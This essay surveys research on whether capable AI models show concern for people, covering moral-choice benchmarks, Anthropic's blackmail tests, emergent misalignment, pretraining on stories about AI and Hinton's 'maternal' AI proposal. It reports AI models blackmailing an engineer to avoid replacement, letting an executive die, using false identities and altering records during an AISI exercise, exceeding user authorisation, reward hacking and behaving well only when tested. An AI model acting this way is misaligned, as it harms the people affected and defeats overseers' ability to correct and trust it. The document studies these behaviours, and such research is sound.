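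If intelligence brings concern for others, one might expect more capable models to express more of it. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on model size. Takemoto tested 75 model versions with between 270 million and about a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. He used the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

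The scenarios vary nine factors, including the number of characters, their age and social status, whether they are fit or overweight, and whether they are people or pets. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the probability that a model would spare someone. He then compared the model's nine numbers, *m*₁ to *m*₉, with the human averages, *h*₁ to *h*₉:

*D* = √((*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²).

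A smaller *D* means that the model's choices are closer to the average human ones. *D* was smaller for larger models, and was roughly proportional to *S*^(−0.10), where *S* is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times as large reduced *D* by about 21%, and halving *D* would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering also had a smaller *D*, especially small ones.

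However, a model can choose much as the average person does without being compassionate, because people's choices include their prejudices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that high status raises a character's chance of being spared by 0.3 in the human data. If two models match people on everything else, but one ignores status and the other favors high status by 0.6, both are at a distance of 0.3 from the human data. The measure ranks them equally, and below a model that has exactly the human bias. Takemoto notes that most of the human data came from Western countries and that he was not measuring closeness to any universal moral standard.

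Samway and colleagues found no such trend when they compared larger and smaller models in three families, ranging from 4 to 235 billion parameters. Size had no consistent effect on how readily the models endorsed limits on rights. They tested far fewer models than Takemoto did, so they could have missed a small effect, but both results can also be right. Reproducing average human choices depends partly on prediction, and larger models predict better. There is no similar average answer to learn about whether a government should read its citizens' messages, and a model that predicts better may favor either side.

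Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but they were also more opposed to future changes in their own values.

None of these results suggests that larger models express less concern. They are weak evidence that size itself increases concern, because companies may put more work into post-training their largest models. Takemoto found that newer models were no closer to human choices than older ones of the same size, which is slight evidence that better training does not explain his trend. But 95% of his models came out in 2024 or 2025, so training methods had little time to change.

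### Fictional machines and real models

*SciFi-Benchmark*, a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton University, compares real models with the machines of science fiction. The researchers had a language model list 824 works, including 95 scientific books, and the moments in them when a machine made an important decision. The model described each situation, what the machine did, and what else it could have done. It worked from memory and sometimes got the story wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, for example, Skynet starts a nuclear war for the good of the planet, whereas in the film it sees people as a threat to itself.

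According to the benchmark's automatic labels, the models' bad decisions rarely came from a lack of empathy. The most common reasons were misinterpreting instructions (14.8%), weighing lives and benefits too coldly or crudely, labelled "utilitarian calculation" (14.6%), conflicting goals (11.9%) and questionable assessments of risk (11.3%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%. If these labels are right, conflicting goals like those of HAL 9000 cause bad decisions more often than a lack of empathy does.

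Three people then judged which actions were desirable in 51 situations from six works, including *2001*, *R.U.R.* and *WALL-E*. The table shows how often others agreed with them on the 189 possible actions where all three gave the same judgement. For the fictional machines, it counts only the actions they took.

| Who decided | Agreement with the three people |
|---|---|
| Machines in the stories | 21.2% |
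| Random answers | 52.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model | 79.4% |
| The same model with a good set of written rules | 95.8% |
| The same model, told to swap good and bad | 23.3% |
| The same model, told to swap good and bad but given a very long set of rules | 92.3% |

The rules helped, though perhaps less than the figures suggest, because with rules, the model only had to decide whether an action broke them, which is easier than deciding whether the action was desirable.

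The researchers think their results challenge Bostrom's orthogonality thesis about intelligence and goals. They argue that a machine with broad intelligence would naturally have common sense, so it would not turn the world into paperclips because of a trivial misunderstanding. They also tried to persuade the model to take over the world's economy to make paperclips, in one case by telling it that human survival depended on doing so. The model refused each time, although the researchers accept that this does not prove the paperclip scenario impossible.

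The argument is based on a misunderstanding of Bostrom's paperclip machine, which could know exactly what people want and still value only paperclips. Common sense would help it predict that people would object, and perhaps help it hide its plans from them.

The test also measures moral competence. The model had to recognise which actions people would find desirable, which a con artist could do without having good values. Even if its answers reflected good values, they can't show that those values came from its intelligence, because Google had trained it to behave well. Challenging the thesis would require evidence that an equally intelligent machine could not have bad values.

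One row of the table is evidence for the opposite conclusion. When the researchers told Gemini to swap good and bad, its agreement with the three people fell from 79.4% to 23.3%, though its abilities were the same. This shows that a model can use the same knowledge of right and wrong to choose either, but it doesn't prove the orthogonality thesis, because an instruction in a prompt is not a final goal.

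The researchers have a stronger case against the image of AI as a literal-minded machine. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can usually infer that someone who asks for a lot of paperclips doesn't want the economy destroyed. This kind of training would also be less likely to produce Williamson's robots, which tried to keep people safe by taking away their tools.

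## Do language models act with concern, and do stories about machines affect it?

A language model gives nothing up when it chooses between imagined outcomes or writes a kind reply. We can learn more about its concern for others from how it acts when a person is in the way of its goal. Researchers can now observe this because developers increasingly use models as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can send emails, run programs and use websites without a person approving each action.

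### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as agents in a made-up company. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario, in which a model learned from the company's emails that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used a very similar test to study emotion vectors. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

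Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour "agentic misalignment". A misaligned model acts against the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve. The same models would normally refuse a harmful request.

Some of the models recognised what they were doing, at least in words. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and then argued for doing it anyway. It had been instructed to serve American interests, and it reasoned that it could not do so after the company shut it down. Bostrom predicted this reasoning when he argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. The model's response also looks like moral competence without moral motivation, although the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determine its behaviour.

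Anthropic deliberately left the models few options besides failing and doing harm, so these percentages don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office, where it could usually complain to a manager or ask for more time. Still, being considerate is easy when it requires no sacrifice, and the tests suggest that whatever concern the models had for the engineer was too weak to outweigh the goal in their instructions. This behavior doesn't seem limited to the most capable models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is one of Google's smaller models.

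Newer Claude models do much better. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, never blackmailing anyone. But Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than later models without this training. The later models may also have an advantage on the test, because it is now famous and their training text could include discussions of it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models from several companies still overstep their authority or help with wrongdoing in new simulated scenarios, sometimes apparently out of concern for somebody else.

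### Similar ability, different behaviour

If models differ in how they treat people, the cause could be their intelligence or something else about their training. One way to find out is to change a model's behaviour while leaving its abilities mostly unchanged. Betley and colleagues did this in 2025, more or less by accident. They trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also became hostile in conversations unrelated to programming, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans.

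Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports that later work has shown it can also arise in realistic post-training.

A few thousand examples of bad code can't have made GPT-4o much more or less intelligent, and the hostile version could still do most of what the polite version could. The change in its behavior therefore counts against both the view that intelligence brings concern for others and the view that intelligence destroys it. The experiment does not prove the orthogonality thesis, however, because the hostility was a tendency that appeared in only some of the model's answers, not a final goal.

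When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security, the model did not become hostile. The model that did become hostile seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would secretly give a user bad code, and to have behaved like that character in other situations.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that learned "reward hacking", or cheating on the way their work is scored. The cheating led to wider misalignment. Ordinary safety training then made the models behave well in chats, but not when they worked as agents. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers used documents like those in pretraining to break the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

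### Agents that acted against real people

The engineer in the blackmail test was fictional, but in July 2026, agents in a safety test acted against real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had seven models attempt a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents left the exercise and acted against outsiders. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project. A person reviewing the code rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

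Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it was just trying to complete the exercise and kept looking for a way to do it. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", and it resembles stories in which a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted.

A machine that misunderstands what it is allowed to do can look just like one that doesn't care, but a well-meaning agent that had misunderstood would stop when somebody objected. When someone publicly challenged the code, this agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. That seems like indifference to the people it was deceiving, unless it thought they were part of the exercise. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.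 The agent appears to have mistaken the project for part of its task.

A similar mistake affected tests that Anthropic disclosed the same month, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had accidentally connected it to the internet. Someone who shoots people in a video game isn't indifferent to real people, and would be horrified to learn that the game controlled a real gun.

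AISI's test conditions also contributed. AISI gave the agents internet access, did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, and turned off the filters developers use to block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the agent think it could not finish the task within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, and turning off filters does not remove a model's training. Anthropic points out that the models in its own incidents also lacked these filters but had their usual safety training. Whatever concern for others that training had produced was not enough to prevent the attacks, though the models may have thought there was nobody to be concerned about.

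It is harder to tell whether capability made a difference. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures exaggerate the difference between the models, because most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. They can't show that more capable models care less. However, greater capability made a lack of restraint more dangerous. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider soon enough as the models improved.

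OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer example of a model that became less considerate as it became more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and that it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", meaning stopping before a task was finished.

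The improvement and the decline may have had the same cause. If OpenAI trained the model to keep going when it met an obstacle, the model may have learned to treat a user's limits as another obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through difficulties. OpenAI has not yet established what went wrong. The two models were probably trained differently, so comparing them cannot show that capability itself caused the decline.

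OpenAI's tests are also better evidence about obedience and honesty than about compassion, because staying within one's authority is different from caring about people. A clerk may follow every rule and still be callous, or may break a rule out of kindness.

### How writing about AI could shape a model

A model in the blackmail test is still predicting how a text continues. Post-training has taught it to continue as a helpful assistant, but only in the kinds of situation that the training covered. Anthropic's post-training for the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of chats and included very little in which agents used tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI would behave. An email about an affair, followed by an order to replace the AI, looks like the beginning of a thriller, and AIs in thrillers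 rarely accept being replaced without a fight.

One experiment supports this explanation. When Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in a scenario a name other than Claude, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often. Post-training seems to have tied some of the model's good behaviour to a character called Claude, so that behaviour could be lost when the model played another character.

If models learn how to behave from descriptions of AI, frightening descriptions, such as predictions that machines will deceive people, could help cause the behavior they describe when developers train models on them. Tice and colleagues call this "self-fulfilling misalignment". It could happen without a model fearing death or disliking anybody. The effect could also be greater than the effect of fiction on people, because a model gets nearly all of its knowledge from its training text, while people have plenty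 of other experience to draw on.

### Training on good and bad examples

To test this idea, Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and each cost about $35,000 to train.

The baseline model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly ordinary web text. For a second version, the researchers used a list of terms to filter out text about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This removed about 9% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. Two other versions learned from the baseline's text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One version's documents showed AIs deceiving people or seeking power, while the other's showed AIs behaving well, often after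 considering and rejecting the bad option. Other language models wrote the documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and summaries of film plots.

The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

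The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned answer. For the last column, the researchers reused the matching questions and told the models that they were AI assistants.

| Training text | Matching questions | New questions | Matching questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
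| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 12% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the new questions, though these were of the same kind as the others because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets from material on AI safety. The effect of the bad examples was small and did not carry over. Random guessing would produce the misaligned answer half the time, so the increase from 45% to 51% only took the model from slightly better than chance to about chance.

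Bad examples did much more harm when they came late in training. Tice and colleagues trained two more models, using these examples only in the last tenth or the last hundredth of training. These models gave misaligned answers to 67% and 73.5% of the matching questions and did much worse than the baseline on the new questions. This is better evidence that writing about bad AIs can make a model worse, though few developers would use such writing only at the end of training.

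### What survived post-training

All the versions then went through the same post-training, which used about two million example conversations and then taught them which of two answers was better. The benefit of the good examples mostly remained. The model trained on them gave misaligned answers 12% of the time, compared with 41% for the baseline.

Surprisingly, the model that had seen bad examples throughout its training began as the worst of the four and finished second best, at 27%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of that behaviour.

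This explanation does not cover all the results. The models that saw bad examples only near the end gave misaligned answers about 47% of the time after post-training, worse than the baseline. The model that saw them throughout began to improve before post-training, while it was still learning from bad examples, and the researchers could not explain why. They could afford to train each version only once, so chance may have produced some of these differences. The results do not establish that frightening stories are harmless or that they are good for models.

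The tests also measured something narrower than concern. To answer the question about the successor correctly, a model has to be honest and loyal to its developers, which it could be without caring what happens to anyone. Tice and colleagues gave the models a separate personality test that included the dark triad traits. One item covers how the model would reply to someone who wants to destroy another person's business in revenge. Before post-training, the model with good examples showed less psychopathy and Machiavellianism than the baseline, but post-training removed most of the differences between the versions. The versions hardly differed on broader traits, including agreeableness. The good examples seem to have taught the model how a trustworthy AI acts in a crisis, without making it much kinder in general.

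They also did not protect models against emergent misalignment and lowered average scores on tests of knowledge and skill by two to four percentage points.

### Reasons and stories

Kutasov and colleagues worked with much more capable models and tested how the models behaved as agents. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an agent resisted a temptation like those in the tests. The model's average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the agent in the examples also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

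The researchers got a similar improvement with far less text, using conversations in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma but faced no temptation itself. Training a model to give better advice also made it behave better, even though a model can talk well about ethics and still blackmail someone. The quality of the advice mattered. The researchers had Claude revise each answer to fit the principles that Anthropic wants it to follow, and without this step the rate was 19%.

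Anthropic set out those principles in a document it calls Claude's constitution, which also describes the character it wants Claude to have. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on a large collection of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved admirably. Although the collection was not designed around the blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. That is still short of the released models' perfect scores, which must therefore depend on other training as well. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

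Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, and a smaller set of stories helped even without the documents. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations. They described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, such as when it set a boundary or dealt with criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these details mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

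Tice and colleagues found that fiction had much less effect than documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. They added stories to the later part of a model's training, including public-domain novels that they had rewritten, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. In many of the stories the AI was a minor character, and most of the text dealt with plot and scenery. The models were also much smaller than Claude, and may have been unable to apply the example of a loyal friend in a novel to a question about an AI deceiving its developers.

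### Were the stories to blame?

Anthropic has also said it believes the blackmail came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Kutasov and colleagues are more careful in their technical account, and say only that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

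Anthropic's experiments show that certain texts can improve a model's behaviour, but not that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail. Extra lessons may help a child who spells badly, whatever the cause of her bad spelling. To test the explanation directly, Anthropic would have to remove those stories from a Claude model's pretraining text and repeat the blackmail test, and neither of its accounts describes such an experiment.

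The results from Tice and colleagues make the explanation more plausible, since removing text about AI reduced misaligned answers and adding bad examples late in training increased them. But their filter removed news, research and writing about AI safety along with the fiction, and their bad examples also mixed these forms. Both groups tested hopeful stories separately, but not frightening ones, so these studies can't show whether *The Terminator* has done more harm than newspaper articles about it, or than essays by researchers who worry about deceptive machines. The essays may be the more likely cause of misaligned answers in the experiments by Tice and colleagues, because the questions and invented documents used there came from such material.

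A model could also have learned to blackmail without any stories about AI. Crime novels and court reports describe many people who threaten to reveal a secret to protect themselves, and a model may have learned from these texts how to write a convincing threat. The Next Web calls Anthropic's explanation plausible but doubts whether it is complete.

If frightening stories do have some effect, adding good examples may work better than removing the stories. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, taking out 9% of the text reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 31%, while adding 1% of good examples reduced them to 9%. They suggest that the filtered training text contained hardly any cases of an AI facing a serious choice, so the model had no examples of one choosing well.

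## Could concern for people be built into a more capable machine?

Developers can still test and retrain today's models when they behave badly. Some researchers want to give machines a concern for people that would last even if they became much more intelligent than their makers. The best-known proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks machines should care about people as a mother cares about her baby. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind language models, and has warned about the dangers of AI since leaving Google in 2023.

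### Hinton's mother and baby

Like Bostrom, Hinton expects almost any capable agent to try to keep existing and gain control, because both help it achieve its other goals. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep such machines submissive would not work. Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton warned the machines might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. The only case Hinton knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

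Two years earlier, he had mentioned the same case as a reason for doubt. In an interview with Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, he said that biology makes a mother unable to stand her baby's crying, and that mother and baby differ much less in intelligence than people and future machines will. That larger gap in intelligence is still a difficulty for his proposal, but he now hopes engineers can do for machines what evolution did for mothers.

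Hinton explained this idea more fully to Zhao (2025) in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said technology companies picture AI as a brilliant assistant to a human boss, an arrangement he considers hopeless once the assistant is more intelligent than the boss. He wants machines that care more about people than about themselves.

Such a machine might be able to rewrite its own code and remove its concern. Hinton thinks it would not want to. He says most mothers, if asked, would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because it would be bad for the baby. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that Hinton repeated the argument in Tenerife in October 2026, adding that a mother may long for sleep when her baby cries without wanting to lose the instinct that wakes her.

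This is the goal-keeping argument applied to a kind agent. The argument is good, but it applies equally to an agent with a faulty version of kindness. If developers meant to make a machine want people to be well but accidentally made it want them to be calm, the machine would have the same reason to resist correction.

Hinton claims only that "most" caring machines would keep their concern. He expects those machines to restrain any rogue machine, since people could not. That would work only if the caring machines were together more powerful than the rogue ones, and he has not explained what would ensure this.

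He also admitted in Las Vegas that it was not clear to him how to build a caring machine, and at a later conference in Toronto, according to BetaKit, he called his proposal "the best I can do here, so far". He suggests choosing training text more carefully, since nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, but he says this would not solve the whole problem. He would also like countries to set up institutes that test ways of making AI not want to take over. The countries could share methods that worked without revealing how they made their best models.

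In *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hinton complains that hardly anyone is putting much effort into making machines that care. By October 2026 he was telling The Telegraph that humanity would be "toast" without such machines. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* points out that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first. Even if they found one, they might struggle to confirm that it had worked, because a model that notices a test may behave better until the test is over. Hinton calls this problem the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests.

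### Objections to an AI mother

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who created an influential collection of labelled pictures for training AI, told Egan that Hinton's proposal was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and says nobody should give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. A year later, on a panel with Hinton, she again called AI a tool (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*).

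Li and Hinton disagree partly about what AI will become. People don't need AI to care for them like a mother if it remains a tool, but calling it a tool won't protect anyone's agency if it can outwit whoever tries to control it. Li's objection matters even in the future Hinton describes, because people could be safe and well looked after and still have no say in their own lives.

A baby has less control than Hinton suggests. It can make its mother come, but she decides whether it needs milk, sleep or a medicine it hates. That is reasonable with a baby, and parents gradually hand over such decisions as a child grows up. People would never catch up with a superintelligent machine, so it might never hand anything over. According to one of Hinton's slides in Toronto, caring machines would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential". A machine with that opinion of people might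 behave like Williamson's robots, which took away anything dangerous. To avoid this, its makers would have to make it want people to run their own lives, even when they do so badly.

Parental love is also partial. A father who would do anything to get his daughter into a good school may not think much about the child who loses the place. Hinton says a mother's care is unconditional because she wants the best for her child whatever its abilities, but she need not feel the same about other people's children. A company's machine might treat only the company's customers as its babies, and an army's machine only one country's citizens. At a New York conference that Lichtenberg reported on, Hinton said evolution had made humans loyal to their own group and "extremely nasty to the other tribe", though he did not connect this with mothers.

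A machine that cared about everyone would still face hard decisions, because people want incompatible things. Hinton compares aligning AI with human values to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. A mother who loves both her sons still has to decide what to do when they fight over a toy.

Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that there is a maternal instinct to copy. Many women do not feel an immediate connection with their baby, and research suggests that the bond often develops over time. TechCentral.ie calls Hinton's metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. Hinton could answer this by talking about parents in general. Harrison Dupré's objection also affects the engineering. If parents learn to care partly by looking after a child, developers may not be able to install concern as a single instinct.

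The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the idea that AI companies are creating beings. Lichtenberg quotes his view that they are creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings. He may be right that models experience nothing, but Hinton's proposal doesn't require them to. Even if a model is only playing a character, how that character treats people matters once the model can send email and run programs.

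### Making harm to others costly

Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) propose in *Preventing antisocial robots* that concern could be built into a machine by giving it an internal state that gets worse when others come to harm. They argue that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions and respond with suitable words or expressions, and that a machine with only those skills would resemble a sociopath.

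Their alternative begins by making the machine vulnerable. The machine would have to keep some internal condition within safe limits, as an animal does with its temperature and energy. It would learn which events threaten that condition, and then come to treat signs of harm in others as partly a threat to itself.

Yoshida and Man (2024) tested a simple version of this idea in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. They trained simulated agents to maintain their own well-being in three small environments. Agents learned to help a partner when their own internal state worsened along with the partner's, but not when they could only observe the partner's state.

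Designers might build concern for people into a robot by subtracting points for any harm it causes. In an invented example, a delivery robot gets 10 points for taking a short cut through a crowd, which would cause 3 units of harm, and 7 points for a harmless detour. If each unit of harm subtracts *w* points, the short cut is worth 10 − 3*w*. The robot takes the detour whenever *w* is greater than 1. With *w* = 2, the short cut is worth 4 points, less than the detour's 7. If *w* is less than 1, the robot goes through the crowd despite the harm.

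If the robot can switch off its distress sensor and is penalized only for the distress it detects, the short cut is worth 10 again, and people get hurt. A robot whose goal was people's safety would still count the 3 units, because it could predict that they would be hurt whether or not it was watching. Hinton's argument about mothers also depends on this difference. A mother would refuse to lose her reaction to crying because she cares about the baby. If she merely couldn't bear the sound, she might be happy to lose that reaction.

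Researchers could test whether they had succeeded by giving the machine an easy way to avoid detecting harm and seeing whether it still helped. They would also need to check whether it helped when helping put its own condition at risk. Vulnerability gives a machine a built-in reason to protect itself, and self-protection is one of the tendencies Hinton fears. If such a machine turned out to have feelings, its makers would have created something that could suffer.

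In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want to combine internal empathy with outside supervision. Their machine would have a sense of self, reflect on its actions, and work out and share what others feel. Automated tools would find, explain and correct differences between its values and people's, and humans would make the final decisions. They think both are needed because a machine that understands minds well can use that understanding to help people or to deceive them.

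This is a sensible precaution against a machine like the con artist. But Zeng and colleagues also want humans and machines to shape their values together, so that human values change too. That would make success hard to recognise, because if people and a superintelligent machine came to agree, the machine might have learned from them or simply persuaded them.

### Writing down a character

Anthropic takes a different approach, training Claude with a constitution that describes Claude's character. The company published a new version in January 2026. It uses the constitution, for example, to produce practice conversations and to judge which of Claude's answers fit the description best.

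The constitution has a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons, but it mostly explains Anthropic's reasoning and leaves Claude to use its judgement. Anthropic worries that training Claude to follow narrow rules could teach it the wrong lesson. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help to upset users, even when this did them no good, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person.

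Much of the document describes concern in practical terms. It asks Claude to consider users' long-term well-being as well as their requests, without being paternalistic or encouraging them to depend on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. So Hinton is too pessimistic if he means that no company is trying to make its models care about people.

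He might still object to the order of priorities. The constitution asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and generally ranks this above its other ethical principles, because training could give a model bad values without anyone noticing. Anthropic presents oversight and good values as insurance for each other. If Claude's values turn out to be bad, people can correct it, and if it ever escapes oversight, it may still treat people decently. This is better than relying on either alone, though the same faulty training could damage both.

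Success would mean that Claude acted with concern in situations unlike those in its training, even when it had to give something up and had no reason to suspect a test. Training on documents about the constitution has reduced blackmail in tests but has not eliminated it. A model could learn to describe the constitution's character well without reliably acting like it. The constitution itself could also be flawed, since a company with commercial interests wrote it and may have overlooked people who are not its customers.

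Zeng and colleagues argue that training models on principles chosen by people makes it hard for an AI to recognise values for itself. But children also learn most of their principles from other people and can come to hold them sincerely, so the origin of a principle doesn't settle whether an agent cares about it.

### Learning concern by living with others

Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, now runs Softmax, an AI alignment company. Egan reports that Shear would rather build collaborative relationships between humans and AI than try to instil human values in machines. Softmax calls its approach "organic alignment" and compares it to the way cells cooperate in a body.

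A developer following this route might put many agents in a simulated world where each does better when the others do well. To succeed, the agents would have to learn what their partners want and which ones keep their promises. The developer could then change the partners and tasks, and eventually include people. The developer would hope that the agents come to value their partners, and not just the rewards of cooperating with them.

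The agents might learn only to make good bargains. A selfish player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma also cooperates, until it no longer needs its partner. A better test would pair an agent with someone much weaker who could never repay or punish it. Babies are in that position with their parents, and people would be in it with machines as powerful as Hinton expects. Harrison Dupré's evidence that parents often grow attached to a baby over time gives some reason to think concern can develop in such an unequal relationship. But that evidence comes from humans, who may already be disposed to form such bonds.

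Agents that learned to cooperate in competing simulated teams might also become devoted to their teammates and ruthless towards everyone else. Hinton blames competition between groups for human tribalism, and he thinks the race between AI companies could similarly produce machines that "aren't nice beings towards us". Developers would have to test how the agents treated strangers, including people who got in the way of the team's goal.

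### Which kind of empathy should a machine have?

Christov-Moore and colleagues want machines to share others' feelings. The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks even humans rely too much on shared feeling. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares it to a spotlight, which lights up a few people and leaves the rest in the dark. We feel more for people who are nearby, attractive or similar to us, and one named child can move us more than a thousand we know only as a number. Bloom prefers what he calls rational compassion, which means caring about people's welfare and using reason to decide how to help.

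He describes an experiment by Batson and colleagues (1995) about Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who is waiting for a treatment that would ease her pain. Participants could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children judged to need the treatment more. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt. The second group probably felt more for Sheri but treated the other children unfairly.

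An AI that talks to millions of people could make this kind of mistake on a large scale. Suppose a landlord, close to tears over his debts, asks an assistant to help him evict a family. The assistant can see his distress in every message, but the family is not in the conversation. If it responds mainly to the feelings it detects, it will favour whoever is talking to it. A related fault appeared in the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warm, which made more mistakes when the user was sad.

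Defenders of affective empathy answer that people may need it to become moral in the first place. In *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000), the psychologist Martin Hoffman describes what happens when a child hits another and a parent points out that the other child is crying. The first child feels some of that distress and connects it with what he did. After many such episodes, he comes to feel that hurting people is wrong, not just know that adults forbid it. Psychopaths seem to support this account, because they tend to have little affective empathy and can often recite moral rules without caring about them.

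Bloom replies that psychopaths have other problems, such as poor self-control, and that empathy is a weak guide to how people behave. He cites a review by Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014) that found a correlation of only about −.11 between empathy and aggression. But Hoffman's claim is about how concern develops, and a weak correlation among adults doesn't refute it. Shared distress could help children learn to care even if adults can later care without it.

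Machines may not need to learn in the same way. In the experiment by Yoshida and Man, agents that only observed a partner's state did not help, but they had been trained to look after only themselves, so observing a partner in trouble gave them no reason to act. A designer could include the partner's well-being in the agent's goal from the start, which would be closer to compassion than to shared distress.

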